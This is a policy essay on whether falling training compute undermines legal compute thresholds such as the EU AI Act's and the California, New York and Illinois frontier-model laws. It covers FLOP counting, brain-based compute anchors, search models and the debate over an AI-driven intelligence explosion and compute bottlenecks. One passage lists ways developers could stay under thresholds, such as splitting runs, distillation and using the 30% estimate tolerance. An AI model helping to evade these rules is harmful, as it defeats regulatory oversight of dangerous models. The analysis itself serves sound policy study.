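# Cheaper AI training methods and the reliability of compute thresholds

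## What compute thresholds are and how cheaper training could defeat them

A compute threshold is a number written into a law or policy. If developers use more arithmetic operations than that number to train an AI model, certain duties apply to the model or to them. The European Union and three American states have such thresholds in statute, and a US federal order contained one until January 2025. Their purpose is to pick out the few models that may be dangerous enough to deserve safety assessments and incident reports, and to leave other developers alone. (A compute cap, which some proposals contain, is stricter: it limits how much compute anyone may use at all.)

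Compute thresholds rely on the fact that models trained with more operations have tended to be more capable. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations, while a threshold written into a statute stays fixed until the legislature changes it. Regulators can correct for this every few years if the change is slow, but if it is fast, the thresholds may stop covering the models they were meant for.

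### Counting the operations

Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which engineers use to rate a chip's speed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, likens the FLOP count to the distance a car has travelled. Thresholds apply to this total, and a small cluster running for a year can reach the same total as a large one running for a week.

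Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, in a very large and varied body of text. In post-training, developers fine-tune the model on selected examples and use reinforcement learning to strengthen the kinds of answer that score well. Pretraining has usually taken most of the compute, but post-training's share is growing. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, cites an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on post-training.

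For most language models a short formula gives the total:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens. The six comes from two steps. Running one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about four. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

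6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

These figures are close to those of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. For that model, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 from the short formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation that allows for the extra work of long texts, a gap of about 6%. A more important refinement applies to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks. For these models, N covers only the parameters active for each token, so a model can be far larger than one would infer from its training compute.

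Analysts can also estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the seconds they ran, and the share of peak speed they achieved. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips for Llama 3.1 405B. Each peaks near 10^15 FLOP per second, and language model training typically achieves 20% to 60% of peak. At 40%, a cluster of that size would take about 64 days to perform the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP in the earlier example. An outsider who knows roughly what chips a company owns can therefore check a declared figure without seeing the model's design.

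### The thresholds now in law

The example model's training compute is 3.6 times the European threshold and about a third of the American one. To reach the American threshold with the same 400 billion parameters, a developer would need to train on about 42 trillion tokens.

| Rule | Line (FLOP) | What crossing it triggers | Counts post-training? | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk: notification, model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Yes | Duties apply since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
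| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | Reports to the federal government | Not specified | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Transparency and incident reports; above $500 million in yearly revenue, also a public safety framework and risk summaries | Yes | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Close to California's, with a filed disclosure statement above $500 million | Yes | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
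| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 10^26 | Close to California's, with a yearly independent audit above $500 million | Yes | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 2028 |

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* define a frontier model in almost the same words. All three count compute from the original training run and from "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. The likeness is deliberate. New York first used compute to decide which developers counted as large, then replaced that test with California's revenue threshold (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe New York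 as also requiring more than $100 million in compute costs, but the amended definition contains no such condition. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), regards the three laws together as a de facto national standard.

The EU has the most detailed rules for counting compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are not binding, but they set out how the Commission will enforce the AI Act. Under them, a provider should as a general rule count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes compute used to generate private synthetic data, meaning training text that another model wrote. A developer that generates 100 samples and keeps ten counts the compute for all 100. If a developer merges existing models, the compute used to train them also counts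 toward the total.

Providers need not count the compute used for exploratory research that leads to more efficient training techniques, or for failed experiments whose results they discard. In distillation, which trains one model, usually a smaller one, to imitate another, they also need not count the training of the parent model. A distilled model can therefore have a low compute count even when its parent required a very large training run.

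Counting post-training compute only partly closes the gap, because some post-training uses very little. Erben and colleagues examined Tülu 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on Meta's model. One stage, which taught the model to prefer better-rated answers, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the original training compute. It raised the average test score modestly, from 58.2 to 61.2, but including it in the total would not push any model over a threshold.

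Unlike the American thresholds, the European one creates a presumption, which a provider can try to rebut with evidence about the model's abilities. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and it can change the threshold to keep up with better algorithms. Under the state definitions, a general-purpose model below 10^26 FLOP is not a frontier model, regardless of its capabilities.

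### Why regulators chose compute

The main attraction of compute thresholds is that a developer can estimate compute before the model exists, because it has to reserve chips and decide the size of the model and the dataset before a large run starts. The European Commission expects providers to make this estimate before the large pretraining run, and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. Capability tests come later, when the developer has already spent most of the money. They also lack a common standard, so two competent evaluators may disagree about the same model.

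Outsiders can also check compute. Cloud companies already bill customers by chip-hours, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points to this billing as ready evidence of how many operations a customer has run.

Compute thresholds also spare small developers, because large amounts of compute are expensive. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the cost of developing GPT-4 at "much more" than $100 million, which a university group or a young company would not spend by accident. The California Legislature gave this as a reason in the findings that open its act, which describe tracking the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

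Policy researchers dispute how well compute indicates risk, but few other measures are available as early. In its findings, the California legislature also recognized that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. This concern bears directly on cheaper training, but the legislature left it to later legislation, which it said the state may need.

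### The argument from cheaper training

A training recipe here means everything that determines how a model is trained: its architecture, data, optimiser, schedule, reinforcement learning and numerical format. The argument against fixed thresholds has four steps.

1. Many training recipes reach the same capability, at very different cost in compute.
2. Compute costs money, so developers look for the cheap recipes even where no rule applies.
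3. The search speeds up as models improve, because stronger models help with it.
4. A fixed line therefore comes to miss capable models.

How much cheaper a recipe has to be depends on where a model starts. The example model needs a saving of 3.6 times to slip under the European line. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every h years, a model that first took C operations falls below a threshold T after

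h × log2(C / T) years.

The model in the example reaches the threshold after 1.85 halvings. A model that starts at ten times the threshold needs 3.3, and one that starts at a hundred times needs 6.6. Because the number of halvings grows with the logarithm of the starting margin, even a large margin lasts a limited time. If the required compute halved every year (a round number for illustration, not an estimate), the model that starts at a hundred times the threshold would fall below it in less than seven years.

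Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, gave the clearest early statement of the second premise in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (2024), published on his site Hyperdimensional. Ball compared compute thresholds with the Dodd-Frank Act, which regulates American banks differently according to their capital. Banks want to grow, so on the whole they move towards the regulated category, whereas compute is a cost, which businesses try to reduce. Companies with few chips, including most start-ups and the Chinese firms under US export controls, have to economise. The richest laboratories also benefit, since saving a small percentage on a very large run is worth millions of dollars. Companies therefore already have reasons to use less compute, and a threshold adds another.

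Ball's logic is hard to fault, but his examples are weaker. One was a model from the company Cohere that outperformed the original GPT-4 with about an eighteenth of the parameters. Parameters are only one factor in 6 × N × D, though, and a small model trained on enough text can take as much compute to train as a large one. Another was a method from the Japanese company Sakana AI for merging existing open models with very little new computation. Ball conceded that nobody yet knew how widely it would work, and the later European guidelines count the compute used to train the original models toward the merged model's total.

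Cheaper training methods also do not necessarily lead developers to use less compute. A developer that halves the cost of training a model can keep the savings or spend the same budget on a better model. According to Erben and colleagues, the industry has mostly done the latter, and training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. While that pattern holds, the leading models will exceed a fixed threshold by a growing margin. The models that fall below it will come from followers, who match the previous year's abilities with a fraction of the compute. Ball expected a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP to cover much of the AI industry in time, as chips become cheaper. This is compatible with the fourth premise, because a fixed threshold can cover a growing number of models and still miss some that are as capable as those it first covered.

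The third premise, that AI systems help find training methods that need less compute, affects how quickly a fixed threshold becomes unreliable. If it is false, human researchers still find such methods and the threshold still becomes less reliable, but a regulator with the power to revise it might well keep pace. If it is true, each generation of models shortens the wait for the next reduction in compute, and a revision that takes two years to pass may be out of date when it takes effect. The premise therefore matters most for rules that only a legislature can change.

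Whether a compute threshold misses a cheaply trained model depends on what the threshold is meant to catch. The EU Act aims at capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the European Commission says that it does not take this to mean a fixed level. On that reading, a cheap model that equals the leaders of two years ago falls outside the class the Act covers, so the threshold has not missed it. The state laws define catastrophic risk by what a model might help to bring about, for instance through expert-level assistance with a biological weapon. A model with that ability remains dangerous after newer models overtake it, unless defences have improved. Cheaper training is therefore a manageable problem if the aim is to watch the frontier, at least while the leading developers keep spending, but a serious one if the aim is to catch every model with a given dangerous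 ability.

### Ordinary efficiency and deliberate avoidance

A developer can fall below a compute threshold without intending to, because it trains as efficiently as it can. Another may check the threshold first and arrange its training to stay below it, but the state laws treat both developers alike.

Developers pay for every operation, so the price of compute gives them a reason to use less of it at any scale. The burden of regulation begins only at the threshold, so avoiding it tempts mainly those who plan to land slightly above. A laboratory planning a run at five times the threshold would have to give up too much to get below it. American penalties are also small compared with the cost of training. California's reach $1 million per violation, while those in New York and Illinois reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Fines are only part of what compliance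 costs, but at least under these state laws, saving money on compute looks like a much stronger motive than avoiding regulation.

A developer that does aim to stay under a threshold can split or outsource the work, or train less and let the finished model use more inference compute, the operations spent on producing each answer. In Europe it can make its synthetic data public, since the compute used to generate public data does not count, or it can distil a small model from a large one. The Commission also accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, so a model declared below the threshold at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could actually have used 1.17 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues warn that each definition of what counts gives developers an incentive to choose designs that technically comply but defeat the threshold's purpose.

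Audits and hardware records can expose a developer that splits its training runs or misstates its total compute. A developer that stays under the threshold by training more efficiently declares its compute correctly, so only a different rule would cover it.

Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, set the first compute threshold in force anywhere, so any earlier fall in the compute needed for a given capability was not caused by efforts to avoid a threshold. Signs of avoidance would include models bunched just under 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, or sudden growth in the kinds of compute that do not count towards the thresholds.

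Several kinds of evidence bear on the four premises, and none covers them all. Controlled experiments, in which researchers change one ingredient of a recipe and hold the rest constant, most directly test whether recipes differ much in cost, but few researchers can afford them at the scale where the thresholds lie. Statistical estimates can show how fast the required compute has fallen, but not why. Evidence of motive has to come from case records, which show who found a method, what they wanted from it, and sometimes whether an AI system took part. Developers' own disclosures give the closest view of the largest runs and of how much research AI systems now do, but developers choose what to disclose. Theory can partly address how cheap training could eventually become, and whether faster search leads to still faster search or runs into diminishing returns. Assessing the fourth premise requires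 all of these, together with policy analysis of which capabilities a threshold is supposed to catch.

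## Theoretical arguments about how cheap training could become and how fast the search could go

### The human brain as a case of cheap learning

If every method of training a model to have a dangerous capability needs more than 10^26 FLOP, the legal thresholds will remain reliable however hard developers try to reduce compute. Human learning is the main reason to doubt that such a minimum exists. A human brain learns language, mathematics and a profession in about thirty years, and the number of operations involved is, by a rough estimate, below the thresholds.

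*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) estimates how fast a computer would have to be to do what a brain does. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training then working for the funder Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. The first models the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it does. The second scales up from a brain region that artificial systems can already imitate, such as the retina. The third sets an upper bound from the brain's energy budget and the physical limits on how much computation that energy can support. The fourth, which Carlsmith discussed only briefly, uses the bandwidth of communication inside the brain.

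In Carlsmith's judgement, a computer running at 10^15 FLOP per second, about the peak speed of one H100 chip, could probably match what a human brain can do if it had suitable software. Estimates based on modeling the brain's mechanisms range from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second, and Carlsmith puts the chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 below 10%.

Multiplying the central figure by the time a person spends learning, about a billion seconds (32 years), gives a total that one can compare with a threshold:

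10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP.

That is a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the American one. The cluster that trained Llama 3.1 405B, running at 40% of its peak speed, would complete that much computation in about 42 hours.

The total varies widely across Carlsmith's range. At 10^13 FLOP per second it is 10^22 FLOP, at 10^17 it is 10^26, the American threshold, and at 10^21 it is 10^30. It stays within the European threshold only if 10^16 FLOP per second or less is enough to match a brain. The calculation also assumes that the operations a brain needs for acting include those it needs for learning. In machine learning, training takes far more compute than a single use of the trained model. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOP to label one picture and took about 10^19 to train. However, the brain's way of doing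 a task may not be the one that needs the least compute, so the true minimum could be lower than any of these figures.

The usual reply is that evolution had already selected a newborn brain's wiring, learning rules and drives, so the 10^24 FLOP cover only the last stage of its training. Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague, allowed for this in a forecast of when developers could afford to train transformative AI (systems that would change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution). As the research group Epoch AI explains, Cotra treated the brain as a proof of concept and set out six ways to estimate how much compute had gone into "training" it. One of these, the lifetime anchor, counts the computation one brain performs as it matures. Another, the evolution anchor, counts all the computation nervous systems have performed since the first neurons, which Cotra put at roughly 10^41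 FLOP, or 10^17 times the lifetime figure.

No developer could afford to run a search on the scale of evolution. A designed search should need less computation, because evolution was not directed at intelligence and involved no reasoning about what to try next. But some of that computation may be unavoidable. If so, a training method that needs as little compute as a brain does to learn could exist and still take a very long time to find.

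Compute thresholds mainly measure the final training run, which corresponds to the lifetime anchor. The evolution anchor corresponds to exploratory research, which the European guidelines leave out of the count. A developer that spent 10^27 FLOP looking for a recipe and 10^24 FLOP on the resulting model could therefore declare only 10^24. Once the recipe is published or stolen, others need only 10^24 FLOP to use it. The evolution reply is a good reason to expect the first low-compute recipe to come late and from a rich laboratory, but not to expect a threshold to keep working afterwards.

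The brain estimate is also no use for predicting dates. Cotra's forecast centred on the 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on the site Astral Codex Ten, credits her report with foreseeing the AI boom but says that this date no longer seems plausible and that most forecasts now fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

### Finding a cheap recipe

Even if recipes that cheap exist, developers have to pick them out from a vast number of worse ones. A simple model of the search treats each attempted change to a recipe as a random draw. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the logarithm (base 10) of the saving follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.3. Half of all changes then make training dearer, and about one in six cuts the compute needed by half or more. The best result to expect grows slowly with the number of tries:

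| Tries | Best draw, in standard deviations above the mean | Saving in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.51 | about 6 times |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | about 14 times |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | about 29 times |

Going from 100 tries to 10,000 multiplies the saving by two and a half, and the next hundredfold increase only doubles it. This is similar to a well-known argument against runaway AI progress. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) calls it the "intelligence fizzle" and presents it as one of three positions in the debate. According to this position, most search spaces are exponentially large and the easy discoveries come first, so returns grow only with the logarithm of the work. If an AI system reinvests such returns in its own improvement, the gains soon level off.

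But developers add the changes that work to the recipe and start the next round from there, so the savings multiply. In the illustration, two rounds of 100 tries each give a saving of about 32 times (5.65 × 5.65), while a million tries from a single starting point would save less.

Savings cannot keep compounding at that rate. If the distribution stayed the same, ten rounds would cut training compute by a factor of more than 30 million, and no real search behaves like that. If the standard deviation instead halves after each round because the good changes are running out, the total reduction can never exceed a factor of 32. If it shrinks by a fifth each round, the limit is nearly 6,000. An AI model that starts at 100 times a compute threshold would always stay above it in the first case but drop below it after four rounds in the second. The number of tries therefore matters less than how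 quickly the possible improvements run out, which this theoretical model cannot predict.

The spread is just as uncertain. If the standard deviation is 0.1 instead of 0.3, the best of 100 tries reduces the compute needed for training by a factor of only 1.8, and the best of 10,000 by only 2.4.

Recipes are also hard to test, because a full-scale test costs as much as the training run it is meant to improve. Developers therefore rely on small runs, but a change that helps a small model may do little for a large one. If the resulting error is as large as the real spread between changes, the best of 100 tries will appear to make training about 12 times cheaper but actually make it about 3.4 times cheaper. More tries do not solve this, because they also produce more lucky results.

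Researchers also choose what to try rather than trying things at random, and better researchers choose better. If the average proposal improves by one standard deviation, 100 tries do as well as more than 2,000 did before. Stronger AI models could therefore speed up the search without running more experiments, by proposing better ones. This is probably the most important way they could do so, given how little the extra tries in the table improve the result.

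The history of uranium enrichment is a reason to doubt that someone will find a cheap method just because one may exist. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 until the metal can fuel a reactor or a bomb, and today's plants do it with gas centrifuges. Lasers can also separate the isotopes, which absorb slightly different colours of light, because a finely tuned laser can excite one without the other. Researchers have explored this since the 1970s, scientists still openly develop new lasers, and no known result rules out a simple version that would fit in a basement. Yet after half a century, the best-known laser methods cost about as much as centrifuges, or somewhat more.

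The case shows that something physically possible can go unrealized for decades. It applies to AI only in part, because few people work on enrichment, governments discourage it, and each experiment needs special equipment and controlled material. Thousands of people work on training recipes, their employers pay them well for any saving, and a small test may take hours. Enrichment also became far more efficient when centrifuges replaced gaseous diffusion, which used dozens of times as much electricity, though centrifuges were not the technology that looked most alarming. The compute needed for a given AI capability has kept falling, so the better question is whether it can keep falling for long enough, and how fast.

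### Two meanings of optimisation power

How fast the search for cheaper training methods could go depends partly on how much effort goes into it. Writers on AI call this effort "optimisation power", but they also use the term in another sense.

Yudkowsky's blog post *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) uses it to describe a result. One ranks all possible outcomes by preference, counts how many are at least as good as the one achieved, and divides by the total. The optimisation power, in bits, is

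−log2(outcomes at least as good / all outcomes).

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives an example in which reaching the second-best of eight outcomes counts as −log2(2/8) = 2 bits of optimisation. By the same formula, finding a one-in-a-hundred training recipe counts as 6.6 bits, and finding a one-in-ten-thousand recipe as 13.3. The measure captures how rare a recipe is among all recipes, but not how much compute it saves or how much work went into finding it. One reader raised this last point as an objection under the original post, noting that the formula does not include the number of trials.

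The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the book *Superintelligence*, uses the term for the effort itself. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading guide to the relevant chapter, puts the relation in words:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make a system smarter by applying effort. In the rest of this discussion, optimisation power means the total effort from researchers, experiments and AI systems that goes into finding cheaper training recipes. This adapts Bostrom's term, which refers to effort to increase intelligence rather than training efficiency.

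This effort, which compares training recipes across runs, is separate from the search inside a single run, where an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts billions of parameters step by step to improve the model's predictions. That search is very powerful, but it doesn't change the recipe. The two connect only when a model from one run helps choose the recipe for the next. More efficient training can then increase the effort that goes into making training more efficient still.

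### A model of the feedback

Let A stand for training efficiency, so that A doubles when the compute needed for a given capability halves. Let S stand for optimisation power. Economists who study research often use an equation of this form, here without its constant:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × S^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much progress increases with research effort. At λ = 1, twice the effort gives twice the progress. At λ = 0.75, it gives only 1.68 times as much, because people and AI systems duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly progress gets harder as good ideas run out. At β = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts the percentage improvement from a given effort by 29%.

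If the number of human researchers stays fixed and AI does not help, S is constant and each doubling takes 2^β times as long as the last, or 41% longer at β = 0.5. Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that each gain in efficiency lets more of them run. S is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = c × A^(1−β+λ),

where c is a constant. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, c × A^(λ−β). When A doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β), so each doubling takes

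2^(β−λ)

times as long as the one before.

With λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, the factor is 2^(−0.25) = 0.84, so each doubling takes 16% less time than the last. With the values reversed, the factor is 1.19, so each doubling takes 19% more time. If λ and β are equal, efficiency grows at a steady exponential rate. In the accelerating case, all the doubling times add up to about 6.3 times the first, and efficiency becomes infinite at that point if the equation is taken literally. Physical limits would prevent this by making β larger before then.

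If the first halving takes six months, a model that starts above a threshold falls to it after these waiting times:

| Starting margin | λ = 0.75, β = 0.5 | λ = β | λ = 0.5, β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 times | 10 months | 11 months | 12 months |
| 10 times | 17 months | 20 months | 25 months |
| 100 times | 26 months | 40 months | 69 months |
| 1,000 times | 31 months | 60 months | 147 months |

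The feedback matters a great deal for large margins but hardly at all for a model just above the threshold, because the compute needed to train that model will fall below the threshold within about a year in either case. (The 3.6 is the margin of the earlier 400-billion-parameter example over the European threshold.) A regulator who sets a threshold a thousand times below the frontier to gain time gets more than twelve years in the slow case and two and a half in the fast one.

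Delays can change these figures without changing whether progress accelerates. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, where each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. The reactor's output doubled every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the neutrons released immediately, called prompt neutrons, had reached the same ratio on their own, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. In AI, the corresponding delay is the time needed to train and test a new model before it can contribute to research, which is often months.

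### Estimates of whether progress would accelerate

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, examines whether AI progress could keep accelerating through better algorithms alone, with no new hardware, which they call a software intelligence explosion. They look at how many times software efficiency doubles each time the total research ever done on it doubles. This number, r, corresponds to λ/β in the equation above, and progress accelerates if it is greater than one.

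They explain the idea with a toy model of a laboratory whose researchers are AIs. The lab starts with one researcher, and each researcher writes one paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, and each doubling lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the one before (2, 6, then 18), the first three take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If each needs only 1.5 times as many, the second takes 1.5 months, and the infinite series of doublings takes eight months in total.

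Davidson and Eth base their estimates of r on work by Epoch AI that compared efficiency gains with the growing number of researchers in a field. The central estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data needs of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems. After allowing for gains that such figures miss, including new capabilities, Davidson and Eth arrive at roughly 1 to 4. They then reduce this to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had ever more hardware to work with, which would not be the case in a software-only explosion.

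That final range has the critical value of one inside it, so the estimate does not settle whether progress would accelerate. It also rests on several multiplications by "perhaps two" that no data pin down. A more robust result from the same paper is that progress can be very fast even if it is slowing down. Suppose full automation of AI research brings the first doubling down to one month, and r is 0.7. The next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and efficiency still improves about thirtyfold within a year. If training efficiency kept pace, a capability that first took thirty times a threshold could fall to the threshold in ten months, without any explosion. (In a follow-up, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulations suggest that AI progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times faster than in the recent past, but not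 thirty times faster without a major change of paradigm.)

How far training efficiency can improve before it reaches physical limits is also a matter of judgement. Davidson and Eth expect the first AI systems that can fully automate AI research to need orders of magnitude more training compute than a human brain uses in a lifetime, which would leave a lot of room for improvement.

The assumption that S grows in proportion to A should be questioned more often, because thresholds count training compute, while automated researchers run on inference compute. A method that halves the compute needed to train a model, but not the compute needed to run it, does not increase the supply of automated researchers unless the developer uses the saving to train a more capable model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes the effects of capability and efficiency. Better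 capability widens the set of research tasks that AI can do, while better efficiency increases the amount of work it does on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI cannot do come to limit the pace of research. If people still have to do a tenth of the work, at their old speed and in sequence with the rest, research can never go more than ten times faster. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also lists hard-to-automate tasks among the possible bottlenecks.

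Even if every task were automated, millions of AI researchers would have to divide a problem among themselves and combine the results. The economist Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that limits on how well they can do this could cap progress, and that models of an intelligence explosion lack a parameter for it. The λ in the equation above covers the problem only crudely, because it makes the loss from working in parallel the same whether a hundred researchers become two hundred or a million become two million.

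### Whether experiments hold the search back

The most serious objection to the feedback model is that research requires experiments as well as thinking, and AI systems that think faster do not by themselves add chips to run experiments on. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to an intelligence explosion driven by software. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also considers possible shortages of inference compute, which runs the automated researchers, and of training compute, which turns their findings into new models.

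Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily more research labour can make up for less research compute, or the reverse. If σ is above one, enough labour can replace experiments, but if it is below one, a fixed supply of compute soon limits progress. At σ = 0.5, for instance, with labour and compute equally important at the start, even an infinite supply of researchers would double the effective research effort at most.

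Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what this does to the feedback. In the notation used above, their conditions for explosive growth on fixed hardware are:

- If σ is above one, λ must exceed β, just as in the simple model.
- If σ equals one, λ multiplied by labour's share of the research input must exceed β.
- If σ is below one, β must be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as efficiency rises. Even a fixed number of human researchers would then produce an explosion, and Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

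The middle condition is enough to reverse the earlier example. With λ = 0.75, β = 0.5 and labour's share at one half, λ times labour's share is 0.375, which is less than β, so each doubling takes 9% longer than the last instead of 16% less time.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. Over that period, wages rose while compute became much cheaper. If the companies responded by using much more compute per employee, compute and labor must be good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu ran the analysis in two ways and got opposite answers.

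The baseline version treats all research compute alike and gives σ = 2.58, which means labour replaces compute easily. The other version counts near-frontier experiments instead, on the assumption that useful experiments must grow with the largest models, and gives σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

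Both figures are weak evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and they acknowledge that the estimate "could be badly wrong" for that reason. If the baseline described research correctly, adding the size of training runs to the regression should not change the result, but adding it turned strong substitutes into strong complements. Whitfill and Wu also describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but when they calculated compute prices in another way, the baseline estimate fell to 0.89, which is below the critical value of one but too close to distinguish from it.

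Davidson and Eth had replied to the objection before these estimates appeared. They argued that more efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. Developers can also learn from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its compute. AI researchers with time to spare could design experiments better and stop the unpromising ones early. Some useful methods, such as better prompting, need little compute.

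Whitfill and Wu's second version weakens the first two replies. If developers use every gain in efficiency to build a more capable frontier model, near-frontier experiments become more demanding as fast as efficiency improves, so developers can't run more of them. Learning from small runs multiplies the number of experiments once, say by a thousand, but a fixed multiple does not change the conditions for an explosion. Those conditions would change only if AI systems kept getting better at extrapolating from small runs to large ones.

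Some recent work suggests that this will be hard. Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also need the most compute to find and confirm. He presents this as evidence on whether a software intelligence explosion could happen. Epoch AI likewise warns that much of the measured efficiency gain may come from a handful of innovations that help more at larger scale, a possibility that earlier analyses of an explosion ignored. But it adds that some of those analyses assumed slower software progress than has actually occurred, an error in the opposite direction.

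The bottleneck is less reassuring for compute thresholds than for the debate about explosive AI progress. It applies most strictly to developers who keep pushing the frontier, because their experiments keep growing. For a follower trying to reach a fixed capability with less compute, each halving of the compute required also halves the compute needed for a full-scale test of the next idea, so the same chips can run twice as many tests. If AI labour grows at the same rate, neither input becomes scarce, and the condition for acceleration is again that λ is greater than β, whatever the value of σ. However, a follower's tests shrink as the capability takes less compute to reach, so improvements that only help at large scale will gradually stop being useful.

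## Statistical estimates of the yearly fall in training compute

Researchers use the release dates, training compute and test results of published models to estimate how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls, because the rate can't be worked out from theory. Recent estimates for language models range from a factor of about 3 to 60 each year, meaning that a developer can match the previous year's result with between a third and a sixtieth of the compute.

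### Adding time to a scaling law

The best-known estimates start from a scaling law, a fitted formula for how a model's loss falls as the model and its training data grow. (Loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better.) The usual form is the Chinchilla law, named after a DeepMind model:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, and N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the extra loss from a finite number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from finite data. Researchers fit A, B, α and β to the results of real models.

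This law describes a single training recipe. To allow for better recipes, researchers assume that a parameter or a token in a newer model does more work than one in an older model. After t years, N parameters count as N × e^(pt) and D tokens count as D × e^(qt), where p and q are yearly growth rates. A regression then finds the constants that best reproduce the losses of the published models. Because training compute is proportional to N × D, the two rates add up, and the compute needed for a fixed loss falls each year by a factor of

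g = e^(p + q).

A developer can match last year's loss with a model smaller by a factor of e^p and a dataset smaller by a factor of e^q, and so needs 1/g of last year's compute. The required compute halves every ln 2 / (p + q) years.

### Estimates up to 2023

The first well-known estimate came from Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They measured how much training compute later designs needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and did not use a scaling law. AlexNet was the image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. By 2019 the most efficient design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, which is a halving every 16 months, or a fall by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

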